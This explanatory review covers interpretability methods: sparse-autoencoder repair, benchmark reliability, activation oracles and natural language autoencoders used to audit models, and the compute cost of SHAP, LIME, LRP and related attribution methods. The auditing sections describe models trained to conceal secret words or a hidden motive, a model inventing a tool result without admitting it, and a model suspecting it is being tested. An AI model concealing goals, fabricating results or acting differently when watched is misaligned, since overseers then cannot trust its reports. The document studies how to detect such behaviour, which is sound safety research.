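| GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval | Gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotation and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the dictionary much less faithful by this measure, probably because it forces every feature into 32 of the 768 dimensions and discards the rest. Refitting alone left most of the gap open but still did better than the original. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, however, Lim and colleagues used rotation alone with r = 512, and comprehensiveness improved on all three new datasets.

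Some of the improvement is not specific to unfamiliar data, since GAE also raised comprehensiveness from 1.011 to 1.109 on held-out text of the kind the GPT-2 transcoder was trained on. Scores above 1 are also hard to interpret, because they can occur when the features outside the top 32 push the logit down, so that removing only the top 32 lowers it further than removing all of them. The rise from 1.0 to 1.7 that GAE achieved in some settings may therefore not mean that the explanation is more accurate.

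The gains were small on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, with a public dictionary of about 131,000 features. GAE raised comprehensiveness on HaluEval from 0.7892 to 0.7936, while fine-tuning the dictionary raised it to 0.7913. GAE's advantage over fine-tuning there was mostly speed, since it took about 30 seconds rather than almost five and a half hours.

Changing the directions could also change what the features mean. In one example where GPT-2 is about to predict "American", three features together pushed away from nationality words before the repair (a score of −0.55) and towards them afterwards (+1.39). But Lim and colleagues had picked those three for their effect in the repaired dictionary. When they picked features using the original dictionary on familiar text, the average push towards nationality words rose only from 1.31 to 1.39. The repaired features kept the direction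 of their effect in 94.4% of cases, so their old labels would probably still have fitted.

GAE could not have repaired the "living room" feature, because the encoder does not activate that feature on French text and GAE does not change the encoder. A feature with a strength of zero contributes nothing, whatever its direction. Lim and colleagues list adapting the encoder as future work.

### How reliable the dictionary benchmarks are

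These comparisons depend on scores, but a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they already knew. Three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

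*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Two failed badly. One of these, spurious correlation removal, trains a deliberately biased probe (for example, on data where all the doctors are men) and then switches off the features linked to the bias. On artificial data, this measure ranked a perfect dictionary, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries.

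The other, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the features that matter most to one probe and checks whether other probes still work. With 500 features switched off, its scores fell as the dictionary was trained, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

The most reliable measure was a probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Their broad finding that SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones therefore comes from the most reliable kind of test, but their results on shifted data come from only eight datasets. Even this test did not reliably distinguish dictionaries of similar design. When Chanin trained four close variants from three random seeds each, a different variant scored best for each seed on several measures.

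On Llama, GAE led fine-tuning by 0.0023 on the comprehensiveness score that Lim and colleagues used. They report the score without error bars and trained the competing dictionaries from a single random seed. Chanin's audit did not cover this score, but even on the steadiest measures it did cover, a single run of each dictionary could distinguish two dictionaries only if they differed by at least about 0.004.

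## Language models that describe another model's activations

A feature dictionary returns directions that a person or another model still has to label. A language model trained to read activations can produce English directly, but it is another trained network that can fail on unfamiliar data. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the word "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text. The two main trained readers are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without being given a question.

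### How the two designs work

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will explain. Karvonen and colleagues run the original model on a text and save its activations at one or more tokens (words or pieces of words). They then give the oracle a prompt with the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and the question. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

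h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as h, so activations from different layers need no separate adjustment. The training set has about a million examples with known answers. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the text just before or after the activation, and any document can supply the answer. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, and 64,000 are about the instructions the original model had received.

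Both networks in an NLA are modified copies of the original model. The verbaliser, which writes the description, receives the activation h where a word would normally enter the network. The reconstructor, which turns the description back into an estimate ĥ, has only the layers up to the one h came from. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the summaries it first trained on.

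Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from h̄ and 3 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got an FVE of 0.3–0.4 from the summaries alone and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

An oracle's input can be out of distribution because the question or text is of a new kind, or because the model was modified after the oracle was trained. An NLA takes no question, but new kinds of text and changes to the model affect it too.

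### Testing oracles on new questions and changed models

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets that they had left out of training. The oracles had to identify which language a sentence was in, what a news story was about, whether a sentence had a singular or plural subject, whether a headline concerned Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China (three datasets), and whether a historical figure was male. Each dataset had 250 examples. For each example, the oracle answered three randomly chosen wordings of the question, using a single activation from near the end of the text.

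Models without oracle training scored close to chance, which is about 50% here. The oracles did better, and those trained on the full set did better than those trained only on questions about instructions. Karvonen and colleagues expected this difference because only the full set contains classification questions. The fully trained oracles were therefore familiar with the yes-or-no format, although the topics were new to them. Accuracy also held up on activations from two depths absent from training, a third and two-thirds of the way through the network. It fell sharply near the start, where the activations probably also contain less of the relevant information.

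An oracle could pass many of these tests by recovering the original text from the activation and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter test on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had trained only on the unmodified Gemma. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

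They also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name and asked it for facts such as the person's favourite food or sport. The oracle's accuracy was about 14% on three open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models may not store these facts in a form that is easy to read. When asked directly, they answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts.

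So oracles do extract some information that is not in the text, but most of their answers on these tests are wrong, and they rarely express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. On one test, some of the oracles tried to reproduce the preceding text, the task they had trained on most, instead of answering the question. The researchers also found an oracle's made-up details harder to spot than an NLA's, because the oracle can use the question to produce a plausible answer.

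### Natural language autoencoders on changed models

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing NLAs to fine-tuned copies of four models, with 20 secret-word copies of each. They measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations, on a scale where 1 is the usual spread between ordinary prompts.

| Model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
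|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Llama's activations moved furthest, and its NLA also lost more FVE for a given amount of movement. But its FVE had started higher, so even after the drop it was comparable to that of Qwen's NLA on the original Qwen. Heavier retraining made the original NLA unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers had trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

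These figures measure reconstruction, but an NLA can reconstruct a changed model's activations without describing what changed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the descriptions. On twelve secret-word models, verbalisers trained on the original models produced the secret word at 14–27% of token positions.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activation from the changed model's activation on the same prompt and gave the NLA the difference. The difference is probably out of distribution for the NLA, since subtraction removes everything the model's activations normally have in common. Qwen's NLA named held-out secret words 9.2% of the time. Training it further on differences from other secret-word models raised this rate to 35.8%, but the same training raised the rate for Gemma-3-12B's NLA only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

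In a harder test, an auditing agent had to work out that a model had been fine-tuned on harmful advice about money, medicine or sport. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent averaged 2.67 with the NLA's descriptions of the differences, 3.18 with an oracle's answers and 1.80 when it could only question the models. It scored highest, at 3.55, with an older method that needs no trained reader.

### What the descriptions recover in audits

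Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, an auditor with a natural language autoencoder found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other interpretability tools.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) split auditing into narrower tasks for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One task was to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings tested, Qwen guessed better from an NLA's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's own activations than from the document itself. The activations therefore held information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus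 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so there is less for this test to uncover in a more capable model.

Another task gave Qwen clerical jobs that it could not complete because a tool was broken. In some runs Qwen invented a result and did not admit it. Descriptions of activations from the invented passage sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The test wrongly flagged honest transcripts only about 1% of the time. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

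In a third task, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether a marked answer had caused Qwen's mistake. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, the first 30 with the right answer marked and the last with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed that mark and ran the model again to check whether the mark had been responsible. Neither longer training nor an improved NLA design raised the score on this task much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite another study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

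### False claims and longer training

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims by Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were right 64% of the time about a text's theme, 28% about people and things mentioned in it, and 24% about details. The same post reports that for an NLA trained on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Yet this NLA had a higher FVE than the Opus 4.6 one, 0.70 against 0.61.

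Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims for Claude's NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. They advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by having another model check each description and reward accurate claims. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the reward mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture. Adding the reward only for the last 50 rounds of training made claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

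Longer training without this reward had mixed effects. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose during the first 100 rounds. By round 500, the NLAs had become better at naming secret words but worse at identifying a book's period or the method Qwen had used on a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. A description has at most 150 tokens, so if a quotation from the text helps reconstruction more than the name of a mathematical method does, training favours the quotation.

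One of their experiments tested how well quoted text works without a description. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations reached about 0.8. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA.

### Whether reconstruction shows that a description explains anything

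Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation well from a description shows only that the description identifies the right activation. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case deleting the second, which is the actual explanation, would leave the score unchanged. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, it improves the score by moving the estimate closer to the activation, and a false claim that moved the estimate equally close would improve the score just as much.

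Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' editing experiments are the best evidence on the other side. When Claude was writing a couplet, the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's real activation. Claude then changed its rhyme about half the time. In another case, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude give odd numbers more often.

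Šekrst and Geld accept that these activations affect what Claude writes. They doubt that the experiments show what kind of state the activation is, since a belief about rewards and a stored copy of the instructions could respond in the same way. They also note, correctly, that the support comes from changing Claude's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. Still, the experiments show that researchers can test individual claims in a description.

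Deleting claims gives weaker evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was noisy. They tested only claims about the input text, not claims about Claude's reasoning.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the objection directly by starting an NLA's training with deliberately false descriptions. After reinforcement learning, this NLA had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This result goes further than Šekrst and Geld, who allow that reconstruction can support the part of a description that identifies the activation, because even simple claims about the text were nearly all wrong. The false descriptions usually still quoted the final word correctly, which may have been enough for a high FVE, since an NLA whose training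 began with only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. The experiment used one small, older model, but it makes it hard to treat a high FVE alone as evidence that a description is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods, such as searching the training data. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where auditors most need them, as when a model internally represents a prompt as a possible test but its output doesn't mention this. NLA descriptions contained fewer signs of suspicion when researchers made test prompts more realistic, but an activation that recorded only how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way.

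Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors test claims about what an activation does by altering the activation, and publish the share of checkable claims that are false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and also scores descriptions with a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbaliser. The separate reconstructor guards against a private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor it trained with, but only the claim-by-claim check gives evidence about whether the description is true.

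### What it costs to read activations this way

To describe every token of a 1,000-token text at one layer, using about 100 words (around 130 tokens) for each, the verbaliser has to generate about 130,000 tokens. Each generated token takes one pass through a network as large as the model being explained, which needs only a single pass to process the whole text. Anthropic says its own NLAs generate hundreds of tokens per activation and considers it impractical to run them on every token of a long transcript.

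An oracle can take many activations in one prompt and give a one-word answer, so asking a single question about the whole text takes little compute. But each further question needs another run, and the auditor has to know what to ask.

An NLA needs less compute if it describes only a sample of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response, which took 6,500 tokens at 130 per description. But in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude openly said it suspected a test more often than the sampled descriptions showed signs of that suspicion. These statements took up only a small part of responses that were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample could miss them.

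Bazzani and Mossing average neighbouring activations instead. With windows of 16 tokens, the 1,000-token text needs 63 descriptions, or about 8,200 generated tokens. Averaging helped detect invented results, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage. It made secret words harder to find, because the signal was mostly at a single token.

Training an oracle took Karvonen and colleagues about 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, 12 for Gemma-2-9B and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. Training an NLA requires much more generated text. In Bazzani and Mossing's recipe, another language model first writes about 500,000 summaries for the initial stage of training. The next stage runs for 500 rounds, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation, for a total of 1,024,000 descriptions and up to 154 million tokens. *Selecting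 The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* estimates that training a new verbaliser for every fine-tuned copy of a model would take more resources than the audit itself. Auditors therefore have a strong reason to reuse an old verbaliser. Reuse seems reasonable after light fine-tuning, but it failed on Qwen2.5-Coder.

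## What one explanation costs

Most attribution methods need no training, so nearly all their compute goes to running the model they explain, and you can calculate the number of runs in advance. To explain a million loan decisions a day, a bank would need less than one extra machine with some methods and more than 100,000 with others.

### Counting the calls

Computing exact Shapley values takes one model call for every subset of the features. That is 2^d calls for d features, so each extra feature doubles the number of calls. With 30 features, the loan model would need over a billion calls instead of 16.

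Averaging over only some of the possible orders takes fewer model calls. Each order takes one call per feature, and all of them share the call for the empty input. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) therefore gives the total for m orders of d features as md + 1 calls.

KernelSHAP, one of the methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples subsets instead of orders and estimates all the scores together. It looks for the scores φ that make this sum as small as possible:

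Σ_S w(S) × ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i ∈ S} φᵢ )²

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|, and the scores must add up to the prediction with all features minus the prediction with none. With 20 features, a subset containing one feature has a weight of 0.05, and a subset containing ten has a weight of about one millionth. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* that solving over all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice, the user decides how many subsets to sample.

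Filling the missing columns from several rows of data multiplies these counts, as it did for the loan model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) used 400 subsets and filled the gaps from 25 typical rows of data, so each explanation needed 10,000 model calls. Explaining 100 test cases took a million calls, and the researchers did this for only 20 of their 100 repeated experiments to limit computation.

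LIME runs the model once on each altered copy of the input, so its compute depends on the number of copies. *XAI-Arena* (2026), a study of whether language models can judge explanations, used 1,000 copies per explanation. Inputs with more features may need several thousand, because LIME's linear model has more weights to estimate.

Gradient methods avoid this growth because one backward pass gives the gradient for every input feature. Integrated Gradients repeats this pass at each step along its path, usually tens of times, whether the input has 20 features or 20,000. Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass.

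Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) costs about the same as Grad-CAM. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and R is the share of the score assigned to a neuron. If a neuron has a share of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2.

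LRP needs a model with layers. Support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, two older kinds of model, have none and instead compare a new case with stored examples. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) extended LRP to both by rewriting them as small networks that make the same decisions. The explanation is a sum over every pair of examples from opposite classes, which would be slow to compute directly, but it splits into two separate sums. It therefore takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

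### A million predictions a day

Suppose a model has 20 features, each call takes 0.01 seconds, and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass (a rough rule). The method fills missing features with a single average value.

| Method | Work for one explanation | Time | Machines for a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 calls | 2.9 hours | about 121,000 |
| Shapley values, 50 sampled orders | 1,001 calls | 10 seconds | 116 |
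| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 calls | 10 seconds | 116 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 20 forward and backward passes | 0.6 seconds | 7 |
| Grad-CAM or LRP | 1 forward and backward pass | 0.03 seconds | less than 1 |

The predictions alone would take one machine under three hours a day. Sampling cuts the computation for Shapley values by a factor of about a thousand, but the explanations still need a thousand times as much computation as the predictions. If the bank filled the gaps with values from 25 past applicants instead of one average, it would need about 2,900 machines instead of 116.

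The calls don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run many of them as a batch. This shortens the wait for one explanation. For a small model, it can also greatly reduce the processor time per call, because a single input leaves most of the processor idle. With a large model, a few inputs may already keep the processor fully busy, and then batching saves little time.

### Models with cheap exact values

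Some models have a structure that makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Linear models like the bank's are the simplest case, and decision trees are the most useful, because banks, insurers and others use them widely for tabular data.

A decision tree tests a series of conditions, such as whether income is above 50 thousand, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. If a column is unknown, the calculation can follow both branches and weight them by how many training rows went each way. Brute force would repeat this for every subset of columns. *TreeSHAP*, the algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), instead goes down the tree once and tracks the proportion of all subsets that reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate tally for each subset size because the Shapley formula gives different sizes different weights.

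For T trees with up to L leaves, D levels and M columns, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares the two costs:

brute force: T × L × M × 2^M

TreeSHAP: T × L × D²

For a model of 100 trees, each with six levels and 64 leaves, on data with 20 columns, brute force takes about 134 billion steps and TreeSHAP about 230,000. TreeSHAP's step count doesn't depend on the number of columns, because each path through a tree can test only a few of them.

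Later versions further reduce the computation when there are many rows to explain. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) builds a table once for each tree, which takes about L × D × 2^D steps, and each row then takes L × D steps instead of L × D². By these formulas, the table reduces the total number of steps after 13 rows for trees with six levels, but only after about 4,400 rows for trees with 16 levels. The table also uses a lot of memory when trees are deep. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) also takes L × D steps per row, but without the table.

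Exact Shapley values for a set of trees can be computed quickly only if the model adds or averages the trees' outputs. The Shapley values of a sum are the sum of the Shapley values, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately. This doesn't work if the trees decide by majority vote. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that computing exact values is then NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known algorithm explodes in the worst cases. Developers can often avoid this problem by explaining the trees' average score instead of the final decision.

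They also found that marginal Shapley values for a decision tree and a finite dataset can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, while conditional values are NP-hard to compute for the same tree. Anyone who prefers conditional values will therefore usually have to approximate them, even for a model this simple.

For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact values are hard to compute even in the simplest version, which replaces each missing input with a fixed value. These results describe how computing time grows in the worst case, so they don't rule out exact values for a network with only a few inputs. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows an exception for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. If such a network's width and number of active connections stay within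 fixed limits, exact values are tractable however many layers it has. Few networks in common use meet those conditions.

### Noise in sampled values

Most explanations of neural networks therefore rely on sampling, and two runs with different random seeds can give different answers. Zhang and colleagues show that if the samples are independent, the variance of an estimate is the variance of a single sample divided by the number of samples M. The typical error is the square root of this:

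error ≈ σ / √M

σ is how much a feature's contribution varies from one sample to the next. Suppose σ is 0.2 for two features of a loan application, and their true Shapley values are 0.10 and 0.08. With 50 orders, the typical error in each estimate is 0.028, so a second run could easily reverse their ranking. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 5,000 orders, or 100,001 calls, and the explanation takes 17 minutes instead of 10 seconds.

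*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on BERT, using 500 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. The study explained each review with five random seeds and compared how the runs ranked the words. A rank correlation of 1 means two runs rank the words identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

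| Method | Rank correlation between seeds | Top-five words in common | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 subsets | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 |
| 25 sampled orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 |

Researchers commonly use 25, 200 or 2,000 subsets. With 200 subsets, an explanation takes more than 150 times as long as a prediction, yet two runs share only about one of their five most important words. Even after two minutes of computing, one or two of the five words remain uncertain.

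The 25 orders in the last row take much more work than 25 subsets because each order needs a call for every word. A review of 150 words takes 3,751 calls. That is less than half of KernelSHAP's 8,000, but it took longer, probably because the method reveals words one at a time while KernelSHAP can run its subsets in batches. The sampled orders gave a more consistent ranking overall but slightly less agreement on the top five words, so the better choice depends on whether the reader wants the whole ranking or only the top words.

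Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can change a classifier's answer, and that a fixed number of samples covers fewer of them as the text gets longer. On MNLI, where most texts are shorter, 8,000 subsets gave a correlation of 0.76.

Several common checks would miss this noise. With 25 subsets, the setting with the least consistent rankings, the average squared difference between runs still rounded to 0.00. Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable but doesn't reduce its error.

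Testing the code on a linear model doesn't reveal the noise either. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* compared its KernelSHAP values for a logistic regression with those from the exact formula, and they agreed to within 0.000005. This is good evidence that the code is right, but a feature in a linear model contributes the same amount to every subset, so σ is zero and there is no sampling noise.

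### Measured times

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, timed both explanations and the tests that evaluate them. They used 120-by-120-pixel satellite images, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and an H100 graphics processor.

| Explanation or test | Average seconds |
|---|---|
| LIME | 28.63 |
| Iterative removal of features (faithfulness test) | 13.26 |
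| Average sensitivity (stability test) | 12.15 |
| Faithfulness estimate (faithfulness test) | 3.39 |
| Occlusion | 2.04 |
| LRP | 0.38 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 |
| Random heat map | 0.04 |

Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Klotz and colleagues moved a square of 50 by 50 pixels in steps of ten, which gave 64 positions. Steps of five would have given 225 positions and more than tripled the number of calls to the network, so occlusion's time of 2.04 seconds depends on their settings as much as on the method. The random heat map doesn't use the network, yet it took a third as long as Grad-CAM, so the fastest times probably include a lot of overhead.

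For fast explanation methods, most of the computing time goes into testing whether the explanations are any good. Testing a Grad-CAM map by iterative removal, for example, took about 110 times as long as making it. The test runs the model again after each removal, whereas Grad-CAM runs it once. A stability test has to recompute the whole explanation for each slightly changed input, which is especially slow for a method like LIME.

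Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, timed explanations of a very small network that predicts loan defaults from 21 columns. SHAP took 1,717 seconds, LIME 106 seconds and Integrated Gradients with 20 steps 0.11 seconds. These are totals for an evaluation set, so if that set is the 1,000 rows they used to score the explanations, SHAP took about 1.7 seconds per row.

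They also scored the explanations by comparing the model's accuracy after removing the least relevant columns with its accuracy after removing the most relevant ones. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.55, although SHAP took over 15,000 times as long. LRP took 0.01 seconds and scored 0.54, but when the network used sigmoid activations instead, LRP's score fell to 0.08 while Integrated Gradients scored 0.66. The version of LRP they used divides by a number that can be close to zero in sigmoid networks. A fast method may therefore work only on certain kinds of network.

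These times can't be combined into one ranking because the satellite study measured LIME on images and the loan study on rows of a table, with different models and numbers of altered copies. Small models also benefit most from batching, which probably explains part of the large gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Speedups can differ widely even within a single project. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster way to explain a network that finds prostate cancer in microscope slides. For a slide made up of 1,499 tiles, occlusion took 26.87 minutes and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, took 2.20 minutes, making it 12 times faster. When they put their own version of HiResCAM into regular use, the time for all 87 slides fell from 3.3 days to 2 hours, about 40 times faster. HiResCAM also did better than occlusion on a removal test, but the pathologist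 who reviewed its maps found that it marked more healthy tissue as cancerous than CAM, a simpler method, did.

Krebs and colleagues measured memory as well as time. Occlusion used about 36 gigabytes of graphics processor memory, while HiResCAM used 1.6 gigabytes, so several HiResCAM processes could share one processor.

None of these three comparisons reports energy use. Krebs and colleagues monitored the processor with a standard NVIDIA program that can also record power, so measuring it would have taken little extra work. Multiplying power by time gives a rough estimate of energy use. If each machine in the million-a-day example draws 300 watts, the 50-order Shapley values use about 830 kilowatt-hours a day and the predictions use less than one. But a processor draws less power when idle than when busy, so we can't calculate exactly how much energy one method saves over another from time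 alone.

### Long prompts to language models

A prompt to a large language model may have a thousand words, and each word is a feature. Explaining one output with fifty sampled orders would then take 50,001 calls, or almost 14 hours at one second per call. The noise would probably be worse than in the short reviews that Yang and colleagues studied. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) used a fine-tuned language model to predict the outcomes of court cases and concluded that SHAP and LIME were impractical for more than a handful of predictions.

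Longer prompts also increase the compute each call needs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) points out that attention compute grows with the square of the prompt's length. Doubling the length doubles the number of calls and quadruples the attention compute in each call, so the total attention compute grows eightfold.

The simplest way to reduce the number of calls is to use larger features. If the thousand words form 50 sentences, 50 orders take 2,501 calls, or about 42 minutes. A method can also start with paragraphs and then test only the sentences or words inside the important ones. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a guided search to find which passages of a long context led to an answer, and the search can be combined with existing attribution methods. Searching this way can miss a paragraph that seems unimportant by itself but matters in combination with another.

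People with access to the model's weights can avoid most of the calls. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives, which show how the effect of one token depends on others. It took 1,230 seconds to explain 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens, or 1.2 seconds each. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows reduced the total to 690 seconds but lowered the score on a removal test from 0.58 to 0.54.

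*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) traces an answer back to parts of a long document by combining attention weights from a single forward pass. This took 2.16 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, while asking the same model which parts it had used took 15.67 seconds. The method found more of the influential text than larger GPT models did, but also included more text that was only loosely related. *Rule of Thumb* notes that most commercial models are available only through an interface that hides their weights, which rules out both of these methods.

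### Using sparse interactions

For models that people can only query, researchers have recently tried to learn more from each call. Their work also addresses a weakness of single-word scores. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model scores this sentence +1 (positive), both in full and with "never" and "fails" hidden, but −1 when only one of them is hidden. Revealing either word first lowers the score by 2, and revealing the other then raises it by 2, so both Shapley values are zero. Neither word would appear to matter, although hiding either one alone reverses the result.

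A method that scores combinations can describe this model exactly with one number, for the pair "never" and "fails". The trouble is that 100 words have 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues rely on the observation that only a few combinations have much influence on a language model's output. They write the output as a sum over combinations:

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

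Here m indicates which words the method hides, and k is a combination of words with strength F(k). The exponent is the number of hidden words in the combination, so the sign changes each time the method hides another of its words. In the example, F is 1 for the pair and 0 for every other combination.

SPEX chooses which words to hide according to patterns from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. The patterns sort the combinations into groups, and most groups contain at most one strong combination. Changing the pattern in a known way flips the sign of that combination's effect or leaves it alone, and the sequence of signs identifies the words in it. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, the number of calls for n words is about

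3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n

This gives roughly 25,500 calls for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000 words. A text ten times as long needs only about 50% more calls, but even the short text needs many.

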